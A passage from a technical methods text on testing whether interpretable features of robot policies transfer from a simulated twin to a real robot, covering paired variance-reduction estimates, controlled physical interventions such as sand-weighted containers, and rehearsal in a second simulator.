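Suppose the feature averages 0.93 over 400 twin episodes. In 20 pairs, it averages 0.92 in the twin and 0.80 on the robot. The estimate is

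$$0.93 + (0.80 - 0.92) = 0.81.$$

This is slightly higher than the real average of 0.80 because the feature did slightly worse in the twin on the 20 paired scenes than on the other 400.

If the episodes are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 for the twin scores and 0.20 for the differences within pairs. The 400 twin episodes then contribute $0.15^2/400 \approx 0.00006$ to the estimate's variance, and the 20 pairs contribute $0.20^2/20 = 0.002$, or 97% of the total. The standard error is 0.045, so an approximate 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.90.

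The pairs contribute most of the standard error because there are so few of them and only they contain information about the real robot. Increasing the number of twin episodes from 400 to 4,000 would barely change the standard error, while increasing the number of pairs from 20 to 40 would reduce it to about 0.033.

The method is worthwhile only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores do. Badithela and colleagues measured both variances in pick-and-place tasks, using 60 pairs at a time.

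| Policy | Real–twin correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The method saved over 25% of the real trials for the diffusion policy and over 20% for π0 with four starting positions. With the three easier positions, it saved none; π0 averaged 0.98 there, and the simulator couldn't predict the few poor results. Similarly, when a feature fires on almost every real grasp, the twin helps only if it predicts the few where the feature doesn't fire.

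Badithela and colleagues reduced the noise in their pairs of real and simulated results by using the same random seed for both. For each real starting position, they also averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different starting positions. The seed would also matter when comparing features, because it sets the starting noise of policies such as π0.

The researcher also has to choose the scenes for real trials at random. If they test only easy scenes on the robot, the correction will be too small for difficult ones. The extra twin episodes also have to represent the same kinds of scene. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a library, and in simulation π0 scored 0.772 on those objects and 0.820 on copies of the real ones. With four starting positions, the formula above would lower the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to 0.777. The lower estimate is appropriate for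 a claim about objects like those in the library, but misleading for a claim about the original objects.

Researchers should report the difference for each pair as well as the average, because even an accurate average can miss differences that cancel out. If the feature scores 0.3 higher on the robot in half of the pairs and 0.3 lower in the other half, the correction is zero, although the feature behaves differently in every pair. Because precision is a ratio, they would estimate the average number of correct firings per episode and the average number of all firings per episode, then divide the first by the second.

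### Changing one property of the real scene

A physical change can test an interpretation without a twin. For example, a researcher can fill identical closed containers with different amounts of sand. The containers look the same to the camera, but the activation of a feature for "heavy object in the gripper" should still rise with the weight. The researcher first uses the simulator to work out the expected rise for each extra 100 grams and writes it down, then tests the containers in random order.

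An interpretation can also predict that a feature will stay the same. For example, a "bowl grasped" feature should keep firing under a different lamp. But in the classification by Sedlacek and colleagues, moving an object changes both the image and the movements the robot has to make, so some motion features can change even if the interpretation is correct.

The main difficulty is that changing one property often changes others:

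| Property | How to change it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Sand in identical closed containers | Speed of the arm, slipping in the grip |
| Friction | Different tape where the camera can't see it | Softness and thickness of the surface |
| Lighting | A lamp at measured brightness | Shadows, camera exposure |
| Object position | Measured marks on the table | Viewing angle, posture of the arm, how much the hand hides |

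A heavier container might slow the arm, so the "heavy object" feature could be tracking speed. To check this, the researcher can move the empty arm slowly along the same path while the network processes the observations without controlling the arm. If the feature's activation rises again, its name is probably wrong.

Testing one change at a time can also miss how changes interact. Suppose dimming the light lowers the grasp feature's hit rate by 0.05 and moving the bowl lowers it by 0.10, but doing both lowers it by 0.50. Adding the separate losses would predict a drop of only 0.15. Testing every combination can take many trials, since five camera positions, five table heights and five object positions make 125 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) varies these three factors in up to 100 real trials, using the results so far to choose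 the next combination.

Hickok largely attributes the policies' low success on the real bin tasks to the bin's light weight. Adding weight to the real bin until it matches the simulated one would test this explanation. If it is right, success should rise. However, MolmoAct2 put a single object in the bin in five of nine attempts both in simulation and in the real world, so the lighter bin may not have affected every policy.

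### Rehearsing in a second simulator

Before testing on a robot, researchers can substitute a second simulator for the real world, as Lei and colleagues did when they studied co-training. The researchers name features in the first simulator, then run the same weights in the second, using only the images, joint readings and commands that a real robot would provide. They write down each feature's name, firing threshold and expected precision before a colleague releases the second simulator's labels.

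The rehearsal tests the substitute labels as well as the features. Suppose a feature's precision is 0.86 when researchers locate the bowl from camera images, but 0.95 when they use the hidden labels. The image-based labels made the feature look worse than it is, so the researchers know to improve those labels before moving to the robot.

A rehearsal that substitutes a second simulator for the physical robot can be too easy. Badithela and colleagues treated one version of their simulator as "real" and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. For π0, the correlation between paired scores was 0.97, compared with 0.59 when they used the physical robot, and the variance of the differences was 0.006 instead of 0.090. The rehearsal still served its purpose of checking how often their confidence intervals contained the true average. They could estimate that average from 400 extra simulated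 episodes, which would have been much more work to run on a robot.

Separate simulators can differ more than this. *A Practical Recipe* reports how much various kinds of change hurt five VLAs in three simulated benchmarks and on a real robot. The table shows averages over the policies, where each policy's least damaging kind of change scores 0 and its most damaging scores 1.

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects |
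|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A feature that failed under new lighting in SIMPLER might therefore work well on the robot, where changes in appearance had little effect. A carefully built simulator can predict real results better. *X2Real* (2026), which calibrates both appearance and physics, reports a correlation of 0.84 between policies' simulated and real results, but does not report one for their features.

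Two simulators can also agree because they have the same faults. Most share the rigid objects and simplified contact that Aljalbout and colleagues list, and all advance time in small steps that introduce errors. Suppose a "secure grip" feature responds to a perfectly steady contact force. Both simulators might produce that force in every good grasp, so the feature would pass the rehearsal. On the robot, the rubber fingertips deform and the force fluctuates, so the feature might never fire. To catch this in a rehearsal, researchers would need to use a second simulator that models soft contact or add realistic force fluctuations themselves.
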